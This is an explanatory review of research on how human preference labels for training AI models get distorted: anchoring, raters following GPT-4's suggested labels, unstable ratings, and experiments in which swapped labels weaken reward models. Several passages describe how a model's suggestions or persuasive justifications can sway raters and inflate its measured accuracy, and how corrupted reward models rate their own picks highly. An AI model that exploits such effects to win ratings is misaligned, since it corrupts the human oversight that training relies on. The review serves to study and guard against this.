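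Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that selective recall causes anchoring. In their account, when a person considers whether the answer might be 65, she thinks of facts that would fit 65, and she still recalls those facts easily when she makes her own estimate. But FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a 2019 study by Harris and colleagues that failed to reproduce one of the theory's key results, and Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified.

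People may also treat the anchor as a hint, since someone who asks whether a river is longer than 3,000 kilometres probably has a reason for picking that figure. This would explain why random numbers have less effect, but not why they would have any. The question remains open, though *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that its results fitted adjustment or random noise in people's judgements better than selective recall.

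Suppose a model suggests that a passage is about employment. Under the three explanations, a rater might start from that label and change little, notice every mention of work and overlook the rest, or reason that the model is usually right. Following the suggestion for the last reason is sensible if the model is reliable. Counting how often raters follow suggestions can't show which explanation applies.

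### 410 raters and three ways of suggesting

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much suggestions from a language model change the labels people give. Their 410 raters, recruited through Prolific, produced more than 7,000 sets of labels. Each label was a theme that a rater attached to a quotation, not a preference between two outputs, and raters could attach several themes to the same quotation.

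The main set of 200 quotations came from small-group conversations in New York about the pandemic and vaccination decisions. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 themes, such as "Family & Friends" (as an influence on health decisions) and "Mistrust or Skepticism" (of the vaccine). Five people labelled each quotation, and the researchers used the labels that at least three of them had given as the answer key.

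A control group worked alone. GPT-4 had already labelled the same quotations, and three other groups saw its suggestions in different forms:

- a line of text under the quotation beginning "Suggested tags:"
- the same line with the source disclosed, beginning "Suggested tags from AI:"
- a coloured highlight on the suggested labels in the list the rater was filling in

Raters in all the groups were free to ignore the suggestions. The suggestions came without reasons, so they were not justifications in the sense used here, and any influence they had came from the suggested label alone.

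Many of the decisions were debatable. In one quotation the speaker praises a place called Phipps: "You come, you get jobs, a lot of places don't do that." The suggested label was "Employers", which the instructions reserve for employment as a factor in health decisions. One careful rater might accept the suggestion because the speaker is talking about jobs, and another might reject it because the speaker doesn't mention any health decision.

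For each quotation, Schroeder and colleagues then calculated the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the human raters had also given. If GPT-4 suggested four labels and the majority of raters gave two of those plus one of their own, the overlap would be 50%. The measure ignores labels that only people gave. The table shows the average overlap under three standards of agreement.

| Raters who had to give the label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
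|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions. Highlighting had the strongest effect on unanimity, with all five raters giving 38% of the labels GPT-4 suggested. The 8% and 38% figures measure agreement only on GPT-4's suggested labels, not on other labels. Another group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and 65% of its labels were given by a majority of those raters.

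The suggestions probably affected each rater less than the jump from 40% to more than 80% implies, because taking a majority magnifies a bias that raters share. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 45% chance of giving a certain label. At least three will then give it 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each rater's chance to 70%, the majority figure rises to 84%. This simple model underestimates how often all five raters agreed, because some labels are much easier to accept than others, but it shows that majority voting can strengthen a shared bias.

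Raters found the suggestions about equally helpful, and followed them at similar rates, whether or not they were told the suggestions came from AI. Across all groups, the average rating for helpfulness and accuracy was 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2, slightly above "somewhat".

The suggestions did not save time. Raters who worked without suggestions took an average of 54 seconds per quotation, compared with 78 seconds for those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text and 66 for those who saw highlights. Only the raters who saw suggestions had to answer a question about how helpful they were, which may account for some of the extra time. That question may also have increased the effect by making every rater who saw the suggestions pay attention to them.

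Raters who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task and the community better. The researchers had mixed in easy questions to check understanding, and raters failed about 12% of these, with no significant difference between groups. So the suggestions did not make people stop reading altogether. But nearly everyone in an earlier trial had agreed on the check questions, and passing them doesn't show that a rater thought hard about the debatable cases.

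### When a model helps to write its own answer key

Researchers often test a model by comparing its labels with human ones. The usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that appear among the human labels) and recall (the share of the human labels that the model found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect match scores 1, and a model must do well on both quantities to score highly. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 themes was .47 against the labels from raters who worked alone. When Schroeder and colleagues instead used the labels from raters who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text, the average rose to .79. Llama's rose from .44 to .79 in the same way.

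This can happen without any change in the model. Suppose, as an invented example, that GPT-4 attaches a theme to 20 quotations and unaided raters also attach it to 20, but only 10 quotations are in both sets. Precision and recall are then both 50%, and F1 is .50.

Now a new group of raters sees GPT-4's labels before deciding. They accept six of the ten labels that GPT-4 suggested but the first group had not given. They also leave out four of the ten that the first group had given but GPT-4 had not suggested. The new key contains the theme 22 times, and 16 of those match GPT-4. Precision is now 16 out of 20, recall is 16 out of 22, and F1 is .76. GPT-4's labels are the same as before, so its measured accuracy rose only because the raters moved towards them.

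In the real data, GPT-4's score on the theme "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships" rose from .28 when raters worked alone to .82 when they saw its suggestions. Its score on discussion of a post-pandemic future was already high at .81 and did not change. The suggestions also changed the ranking of the three personal motives for vaccination. Unaided raters found only 4 quotations in which people said they had based decisions on data, the fewest for any motive. Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which tied it for second with getting back to normal. A health department could draw different conclusions from the same conversations depending on which raters it used.

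Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would recommend testing a model on labels it had influenced. But people may do it without noticing, because when a human has approved every label, the labels look like human judgement. The same could happen with preference labels. If raters see an AI judge's verdict on each pair of answers before choosing, their choices will tend to make the judge appear to agree well with people.

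### Agreement after a shared suggestion

Researchers usually check the quality of human labels by measuring how often raters agree, because people who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. When they agree, they are probably responding to something in the text. This reasoning is weaker when all the raters see the same suggested label, since they may agree only because they adopted it.

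Suppose five raters work alone, and each gives a label 80% of the time when it applies and 20% of the time when it does not. All five will give the label about 33% of the time when it applies and about 0.03% of the time when it does not. Unanimity is roughly a thousand times more likely when the label applies, so it is strong evidence that the label is right.

Suppose all five raters see the label as a suggestion, and each accepts it 90% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. All five will accept 59% of the correct suggestions and 17% of the incorrect ones. The raters agree more often than before, but they are only about three and a half times as likely to accept a label unanimously when it is right as when it is wrong. A supervisor who looked only at the rate of agreement would think the labels had improved.

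These rates are invented, and real raters would not be fully independent even without suggestions, since they share a language and instructions. How much less informative agreement becomes depends on how readily people accept wrong suggestions, which the experiment did not measure. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat agreement as a good sign only if they have reason to think the model's labels are more correct than people's own. When a quotation is ambiguous, a suggestion also hides the ambiguity that disagreement among unaided raters would have revealed.

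### Whether GPT-4 was simply right

The raters may well have followed GPT-4 because its labels were better than theirs. They had no special knowledge of the conversations, they had to consider 20 themes for each quotation, and their agreement with one another in an earlier trial had been low to moderate. Someone working quickly through a long list can easily forget a theme that applies, and a suggestion would remind her of it. If so, the increase from 4 quotations to 19 came from raters noticing themes they had previously missed, and GPT-4's score of .47 was unfairly low.

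The two models also agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unaided raters. Llama had an average F1 of .62 when scored against GPT-4's labels. This could mean that both models applied the themes more accurately than the raters did, or that both applied them in a way the people who wrote them did not intend, because models trained on similar text tend to behave similarly.

At an F1 of .62, the models still disagreed often. Yet GPT-4 scored .79 against labels from raters who saw its suggestions, and Llama scored .79 against labels from raters who saw Llama's. Where the models disagreed, they could not both have suggested the best label. A useful test would be to score GPT-4 against the labels from Llama's group. If suggestions mainly reminded raters of correct labels, GPT-4 should score well there too. If raters mainly followed whatever they saw, it should score clearly lower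 than it did with its own group.

The community workers who drew up the list of themes also labelled quotations from the conversations. Comparing both groups' labels with the workers' labels would be another way to find out which group's were better, although the workers' labels would also be one interpretation among several. There is no agreed set of correct labels, so nobody can calculate hit and false-alarm rates for these raters.

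The experiment gives strong evidence against the assumption that people who review a model's label end up with roughly the label they would have given alone. The suggestions changed many of the majority's labels, even though people took their time and could overrule the model. The experiment doesn't establish that the new labels were worse, so it doesn't directly measure contamination. The researchers also didn't plant suggestions they knew to be wrong, which a test of over-reliance would require.

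### Would experts resist?

Schroeder and colleagues did not test experts, but they suggest that people with knowledge of the subject or ties to the community might reject more suggestions. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* gives this some support. It found that people who felt they knew more about a question were less affected by a numerical anchor, though how much people think they know is only loosely related to expertise.

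Expertise doesn't make people immune to anchoring. Röseler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which anchors biased judges' legal decisions and experts' estimates of house prices. Both groups were working within their own professions, but they had to choose a number when a wide range of numbers was defensible. An expert who can prove a suggestion wrong, as a programmer can by running the code, is much better able to resist it than one who has to decide whether a reply is tactful.

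### From labelling a quotation to choosing an answer

People could be less suggestible when choosing between two chatbot answers than in this task. A rater working from a list of 20 themes may overlook one until the model suggests it, whereas a rater comparing two answers has both in front of her.

Comparisons may also be more stable than scores. Ariely and colleagues' students could be led to pay very different amounts, but more than 95% of them valued the cordless keyboard above a cordless trackball. This suggests that an anchor could easily shift a rater's score for a single answer without changing which of two answers she prefers. However, each student used the same number for every product, so the anchor could not favour the keyboard over the trackball. A suggestion that answer A is better, or a persuasive explanation attached only to A, does favour one side. The keyboard and trackball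 were also easy to rank, whereas Wu's raters agreed with the existing preference labels only slightly more often than chance.

Röseler and colleagues tested anchoring directly in a choice between two options. Participants saw a grid of the letters b and d for two seconds and chose between two possible counts of the b's. Before some grids, they read a hint, such as that there were more than 15 b's, and the wrong option was always closer to the hint. The hints did not significantly increase the number of wrong choices. The study tested 60 of a planned 100 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. Giving people a loose lower limit on a count is also a much weaker prompt than telling them which option is correct.

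Schroeder and colleagues' results therefore apply most directly to rating tools that display an AI judge's verdict or select one of the two answers in advance. As a precaution, such tools can withhold the verdict until the rater has recorded her own choice. A justification within an answer is harder to withhold. Every rater of that answer reads the same argument for it, so raters may agree because the same text persuaded them all, even if they never see a suggested label.

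## The repeated-rating study: the same rater giving different scores to the same answer

The claim that a justification pulled a rating away from the rater's own view assumes that the rater had a view. Wu's swapped-choice experiment and Schroeder and colleagues' work on suggested labels could not test this assumption, because no participant rated the same item twice. Survey researchers have repeatedly asked the same people the same questions since the 1950s, and they still disagree about how many of the answers express an opinion.

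### Answers without opinions

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's answers changed so much between interviews that they seemed to be choosing almost at random. Converse concluded that many of them had answered without having an opinion. Such answers are usually called non-attitudes. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the pattern of answers shifts sharply when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Raters have further reasons to answer, since it is their job and some forms don't allow ties.

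A 1974 article, *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, drew a different conclusion from the same interviews. It rejected the claim that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans had real attitudes, partly on the grounds that an attitude can produce different answers at different times. Someone who mildly favours foreign aid might support it in one interview and be unsure in the next, despite having a view both times. Inconsistent answers alone therefore don't show whether a person has no opinion or reports a real one imprecisely.

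### A pair of bets that people rank both ways

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found a kind of inconsistency that imprecision can't explain. They asked 173 students to choose between bets in pairs like this one:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a risky bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

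The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Over six such pairs, the students chose the safe bet about half the time. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of the 173 students, 127 asked a higher price for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Ranking the same two bets in opposite orders is known as a preference reversal.

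In 42.5% of responses, students chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one, and in only 3.1% they did the opposite. Careless answers should produce reversals in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each student had one true preference and sometimes misreported it, but no error rates could reproduce these figures. The students weren't indifferent either, since they had described their preferences as just as strong in the pairs they later reversed as in the others.

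Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is a form of anchoring. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount she could win and doesn't lower it enough for the poor odds. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point, so she gives the odds more weight. One participant said his valuation of the risky bet had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with a student who had played for real winnings. He chose the safe bet over the risky one all three times. He also priced each bet three times, asking 400 points every time for the safe one and 500, 650 and 550 for the risky one. Because he consistently chose the safe bet and consistently priced the risky one higher, repeating only one of the questions would not have exposed the contradiction.

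### Preferences built while answering

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), concluded from this line of research that people often construct their preferences when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs or surgical treatments. In one study he reviews, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

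The economists Grether and Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the original work on preference reversals and designed a study to discredit it, but the reversals persisted. According to Slovic, they disappeared only in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People who rate chatbot answers rarely work under those conditions.

Slovic opens with a joke about baseball umpires. One umpire says of pitches that "they ain't nothing till I call them", which illustrates the view that people construct their preferences. Another says "I call them as I see them", which illustrates the opposing view that values already exist, as body temperature does, and people report them with some error.

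Some evidence from AI users supports that opposing view. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to describe in their own words how an AI should behave, and then to rate answers from 21 language models. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, showed 530 of them their original descriptions. The participants' use of AI had grown greatly, but 92% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited it, mostly in small ways.

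This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the returning participants were reading their old statements, and the swapped-choice experiments show that people readily endorse views they are told are their own. A fairer test would have asked them to write a new statement before seeing the old one. The statements were also general, covering qualities such as factuality and professionalism, and in the original study people's general preferences correlated only weakly with their reasons for favouring particular answers. A rater may want accurate, polite answers for years and still have no settled view about which of two answers is better.

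### Finding the same rater twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who had judged nearly the same thing more than once. Most preference datasets contain few such cases, but they found two usable datasets. In PRISM, people rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the United States rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. The *PluriHarms* scores are not preference labels, because raters judged requests rather than answers, but safety training relies on similar judgements.

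To find near-duplicates, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity compares two lists and reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers paired prompts from the same person's data if their cosine similarity was at least 0.90 in PRISM or 0.70 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, a threshold close to one standard deviation of the differences. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

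Many of these pairs don't involve a contradiction. The PRISM pairs were matched by prompt, but people were scoring answers. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts and only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater gave different scores to different answers, as raters should. In a robustness check on a wider pool of PRISM pairs, with the same 0.90 threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) were inconsistent. PRISM showed people up to four answers to each opening prompt, so the wider pool probably also contains many pairs with different answers. Neither 20% nor 55% is an estimate of how often people contradict themselves about the same answer.

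The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In the other four, they thought one request was worse, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty. On the equivalent pairs, a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 82 of 281 observations. The rest of the 240 inconsistencies, about two thirds, came from pairs that people had reason to score differently. A stricter count includes only gaps of more than 30 points on equivalent pairs and clear reversals of the expected order on the others. That leaves 78 of the 673 observations, or 12%.

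The most extreme case involved two requests for help in running a nuclear reactor dangerously. One asked for steps to override the boron controls and ignore the alarms, and the other for a plan to raise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One person scored the first 100 for harm and the second 0. Most raters saw little difference between them, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording affected the group's scores as well as this person's. In another equivalent pair, about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters also gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the individual differences cancelled out, and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. The reactor requests may not have been quite equivalent, since "ignoring alarms" may sound more reckless.

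### Sorting 44 contradictions

For a cleaner test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. They sorted the remaining 44 cases, whose scores differed by 15 to 90 points, into four classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example and scores from one rater | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference to report | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 (57%) |
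| Constructed preference | A judgement that depends on which consideration comes to mind | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine but uncrystallised | A real view that is still forming | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) |

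The classes matter because they call for different remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or down-weight non-attitudes, improve the question where preferences are constructed, fix the task where it confused people, and train on genuine preferences.

The percentages describe only contradictory ratings, because the researchers selected every case for being inconsistent. They acknowledge that they therefore can't estimate how common non-attitudes are. They also report that content strongly predicted the class, and that all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, counted as non-attitudes. But this result follows from the method, since the coders classed a case as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about its content.

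Even the greeting's scores have other possible explanations. A rater who always thought the reply was fine might put the slider in the middle one time, meaning "adequate", and at the top another time, meaning "nothing wrong with it". Her scores would differ because the scale is ambiguous, even though her opinion hadn't changed. This can't easily explain the score of 10, however. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise within each person's scores.

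Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time either. After the opening turn of a PRISM conversation, people scored two answers from the same model together, and a model can easily give the same short reply twice. The greeting's three scores must come from at least two separate turns, but a reply to "thank you" can deserve different scores after a helpful conversation and a useless one.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

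Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis used PluriHarms and a different definition of inconsistency, which doesn't involve repeated items. The researchers sorted prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme ÷ expected variance of equally many of her scores picked at random

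A ratio well below 1 means a rater scores requests on the same theme more alike than requests in general. A ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to how alike the scores are. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, took the majority verdict with 50 as the dividing line, and compared panels drawn from all the raters with panels drawn only from the half with lower ratios.

A rater with good judgement can get a worse ratio. Suppose one rater gives 95 to a request for help tracking an ex-partner's phone and 10 to a question about how long phone companies keep records. Her privacy scores vary widely because the requests differ so much. Another rater who gives both requests 90 looks more consistent. The average rater's ratio was reliably below 1, so most people's judgements of harm had some structure.

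The 18.6% is also hard to interpret. Panels from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and those from the less consistent half on 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 changes would be 11%, and only the two counts together would come close to 18.6%. A randomly chosen half would also change some close verdicts, but Ghafouri and colleagues give no figure for this.

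The more consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, so filtering would make the verdicts stricter. Part of that link may come from the scale, because a strict rater who scores every dangerous request near 100 has little room to vary within a dangerous theme, while her scores across all themes still range widely. Stricter verdicts are also not necessarily better. The researchers did not retrain a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they describe any benefit from doing so as an open question.

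### Inattention and better noise models

A rater who scores the same greeting 10 and 100 may not have been paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and score unambiguous items consistently. They add that inconsistency varies with wording and content, which random lapses would not explain. The variation with content is not decisive, because raters are probably most likely to lose concentration on greetings. The variation with wording is better evidence, because careless clicking would not have lowered the average for only one of the two reactor requests.

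Another objection is that statistical models can already handle unreliable raters, for example by giving each rater a separate error rate in the Bradley–Terry formula. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on, but they argue that a single noise model treats her like someone who has no preference or whose choice depends on presentation. They also point out that the inconsistent raters tended to be lenient, a bias that symmetric noise would not produce.

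This reply is convincing when each person rates each item once, because you can't tell from one score which kind of response it is. With enough repeated ratings, a model could learn that scores for greetings contain little information and discount them, even without a theory of why. If wording affected most raters in the same way, the model would still miss that effect unless the data included both wordings.

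Non-attitudes may be a problem for contamination mainly because they are easy to influence. If raters have no view of an answer, a confident explanation attached to it could move most of them in the same direction. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test this, since none of their comparisons added or removed an explanation.

### Scores and choices

The bets suggest that labels could change depending on whether raters score answers one at a time or compare them. The closest evidence from chatbots is in *PRISM-X*, where people talked to four models, then ranked the conversations and scored each one from 0 to 100. The highest-scored conversation was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, against 25% by chance. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.57. If there are no ties, this means the scores and rankings put about 4.7 of the six possible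 pairs of models in the same order, on average.

Changing the form of the question therefore changed many individual labels, even though people were judging the same conversations in the same trial. But Kirk and colleagues (2026) found the same overall order of models with both methods, so most of these disagreements look like noise. The reversals between bets, by contrast, ran in one direction and would not average out. Since everyone in *PRISM-X* judged the four conversations together, the study can't show whether scoring answers in isolation would produce a similar bias.

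Slovic's review gives a reason to expect a difference between side-by-side choices and single scores. When people choose between options, they look for reasons and rely on the most important feature, as they did with the lives saved on the roads. A justification provides reasons, so it might help an answer more in a side-by-side choice than when a rater scores that answer alone, but this remains a conjecture.

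### Contamination without a settled view

Suppose the person who rated the reply about Kanye West 54 on one occasion and 87 on another now reads a justification for it and gives it 80. The justification raised her score by 26 points if the baseline is 54, but lowered it by 7 if the baseline is 87. When a rater has no settled view, there is no single uninfluenced rating, so the size of the contamination depends on which unaided judgement the researcher happened to record.

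Averages over many people vary less than one person's ratings, and comparing randomly assigned groups can still show whether a justification changed the average. But the average without a justification depends on how the researcher words the request. Rewording the reactor request shifted that average by 15 points, as much as many persuasive explanations might. Two researchers using equally reasonable wordings could start from different baselines and find different amounts of contamination.

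A researcher can check whether a rating stays the same after changes that should not affect it, such as asking again later, swapping the order of the answers, or rewording the argument for an answer without changing its content. Suppose a rater has never thought about whether a reply to a grieving customer should open with an apology, and then reads an argument that it should. If she still prefers the apology under all these conditions, the argument may have helped her form a view, and it would be odd to call that contamination. If her preference disappears when the argument is reworded, it came from the wording.

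Repeating a few items during ordinary rating work would catch some unstable labels, but a stable label isn't necessarily sound. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater can apply an odd interpretation of "helpful" with perfect consistency. A rater who believes any confident explanation would be just as consistent if every version she read were confident. An experimenter could detect this only by showing her an equally confident case for the opposite answer. If she accepted that too, her ratings would reflect the explanations rather than her own view.

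## The corrupted-label experiment: what bad labels do to a reward model

Unlike a bias that raters share, random errors in preference labels largely average out. We can use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate how much each damages a reward model.

### Random flips and a shared bias

Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a software fault then reverses some of the labels at random. If p is the true share of votes for A and e is the share of labels that the fault reverses, the recorded share for A is

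(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)

When the fault reverses 20% of labels, A keeps 56 of its 70 votes per hundred and gains 6 of B's 30, so its share falls to 62%. The score gap that fits these votes under the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 0.85 to 0.49. The reward model still ranks A above B, as it would at any flip rate below 50%, but it needs about three times as many labels to establish that order with the same confidence.

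Now suppose that nothing reverses the labels, but raters respond to an answer's quality plus the persuasiveness of its explanation. A is better by 0.5 on the reward model's scale, while B's explanation is more persuasive by 0.8. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(0.5 − 0.8) = σ(−0.3) ≈ 0.43

On quality alone, A would win 62% of comparisons. With the explanations, a single rater picks B 57% of the time, a majority of five independent raters picks B 64% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it 93% of the time, so hiring more raters makes the wrong result more likely. After the random flips described above, a majority of 101 labels would still favour A 99% of the time.

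Examining the votes wouldn't expose the problem either, because raters would have voted the same way if B had been better by 0.3 and the explanations equally persuasive. The reward model learns that B leads by 0.3. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a biased AI judge in much the same way, by adding a fixed extra component to the true reward.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through the same problem for a different bias. They hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer emotionally validating answers. If 20% of labels come from stressed raters, and stress raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47 however many raters take part, and the validating answer gains 0.12 in reward. Raters may also agree with one another because they share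 an employer and a workload. In one illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) simulated both kinds of error in a system that learns to combine scores from several AI judges. The system coped fairly well with random noise, but lost more accuracy when simulated raters consistently scored too high or too low. Constant generosity is a mild bias for preference training, because a rater who adds two points to every answer still ranks the answers correctly. A persuasive explanation can change the ranking because it raises the score of only one answer.

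### Swapping labels on purpose

To test how wrong labels affect a reward model, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. On each version of the data, Wu trained five reward models based on DeBERTa-v3-base, a text-analysis model with 86 million parameters, and three based on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2 billion. Wu then tested them all on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

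Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen answer the higher score. The reward margin is how much higher that score is, on average. According to a curve Wu fitted to the results, the margin halved at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy fell much more slowly, as the DeBERTa results show.

| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
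|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 20% | 2.5 | not given |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

At 50%, the labels contain no information about which answer is better, and accuracy falls to chance. Wu concludes that a developer who monitors only accuracy could miss serious corruption, since few quality checks would flag a 0.9-point drop.

### Why accuracy hardly moves

Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random flips below 50% preserve that order while shrinking the gaps. A good model should therefore show much of this fall in the margin, because less reliable labels justify less confidence. If 95% of raters agree on a pair, the best-fitting gap is 2.94. Reversing 16.3% of labels reduces it to 1.41, about half. By the same formula, an ideal model's margin would halve by the time 25% of labels were reversed. Gemma's figure of 32.6% may therefore reflect overconfidence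 more than resistance to noise.

Smaller gaps can still slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a language model more slowly than a much less accurate one. This happens when the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to all the answers the language model is likely to write, so training only weakly favours the better ones. Halving every gap cuts the variance of the scores to a quarter. Developers often rescale rewards, which would undo a uniform reduction but not an uneven one.

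The changed rankings are a clearer sign of damage than the drop in accuracy. When Wu swapped 10% of labels, the reward model reversed its ranking of 11.3% of test pairs, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy figure. Two models trained on clean labels from different random starting points would also disagree on some pairs, but Wu does not report how many.

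Wu also found that the share of test pairs the model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost zero at the 50% level, while confident mistakes did not increase. Random swaps made the model less confident overall, whereas a shared bias should produce confident mistakes, at least on pairs where the worse answer is much more persuasive.

A shared bias is also harder to detect because it affects the test labels too. Wu tested on the original labels, but a developer usually draws training and test labels from the same raters. In the invented example, a reward model that wrongly ranks B first agrees with 57% of the test labels for that pair, and one that correctly ranks A first agrees with 43%. Learning the raters' bias would therefore increase the model's measured accuracy.

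Corruption may also make a reward model depend more on superficial features such as length. In the main text, Wu describes the correlation between an answer's length and its score as rising from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 at 50% corruption. These figures aren't comparable, because 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 at 30% corruption and then fell to 0.15 at 50%, so the evidence supports a growing link with length up to 30%.

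Statistical tests can reveal the damage by comparing a suspect reward model with one trained on clean labels. With five copies of each model, Wu's test detected corruption even at 10%. But a developer with biased raters doesn't have the clean labels needed for the comparison.

### Close pairs and clear pairs

In another test, Wu chose which pairs to swap. In one version of the data, Wu reversed the labels for the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, where one answer was clearly better, and in another, the 30% with the smallest margins. Reversing the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed it. For DeBERTa, the close swaps changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for the clear swaps. The close swaps changed almost as many rankings as swapping half of all labels at random.

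This would make contamination more harmful than its overall rate suggests, because raters who can barely tell two answers apart are probably the easiest to persuade.

Wu attributes the difference to reward models learning mostly from close pairs. The training formula partly supports this. Each label changes the scores in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gives to that choice. A correct label has a weight of 0.05 when the model scores the better answer 3 points higher, and 0.45 when the lead is 0.2 points. So once a model has learned the easy cases, correct labels on close pairs have most of the remaining influence.

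But a reversed label on the clear pair would have a weight of 0.95, so by this reasoning reversing clear pairs should do serious damage too. Perhaps the remaining pairs offset those labels. More pairs can teach a model to avoid insulting the user, for example, than can teach it a fine distinction between two polite answers.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) gives another reason for caution. In its experiments, reversing the labels of the 10% of pairs with the lowest average preference difference reduced the harm from bad data. The reversal was based on the view that most of those labels were wrong. Both results could be right. Reward models may score pairs at the bottom of such a ranking against their labels, which suggests mistakes rather than close calls. Wu does not explain how the experiment measured the margins used to sort the pairs, so it is unclear how similar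 the two selections were.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Wu then used the reward models to select answers, a method called best-of-N. Gemma-3n-E4B, a small language model, wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked its highest-scoring answer from sets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the reward model trained on clean labels then scored the picks. When the clean model picked the answers, selection improved this clean score by 0.335. The improvement shrank as corruption increased, and was close to zero with 50% of labels swapped. Yet every corrupted model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew.

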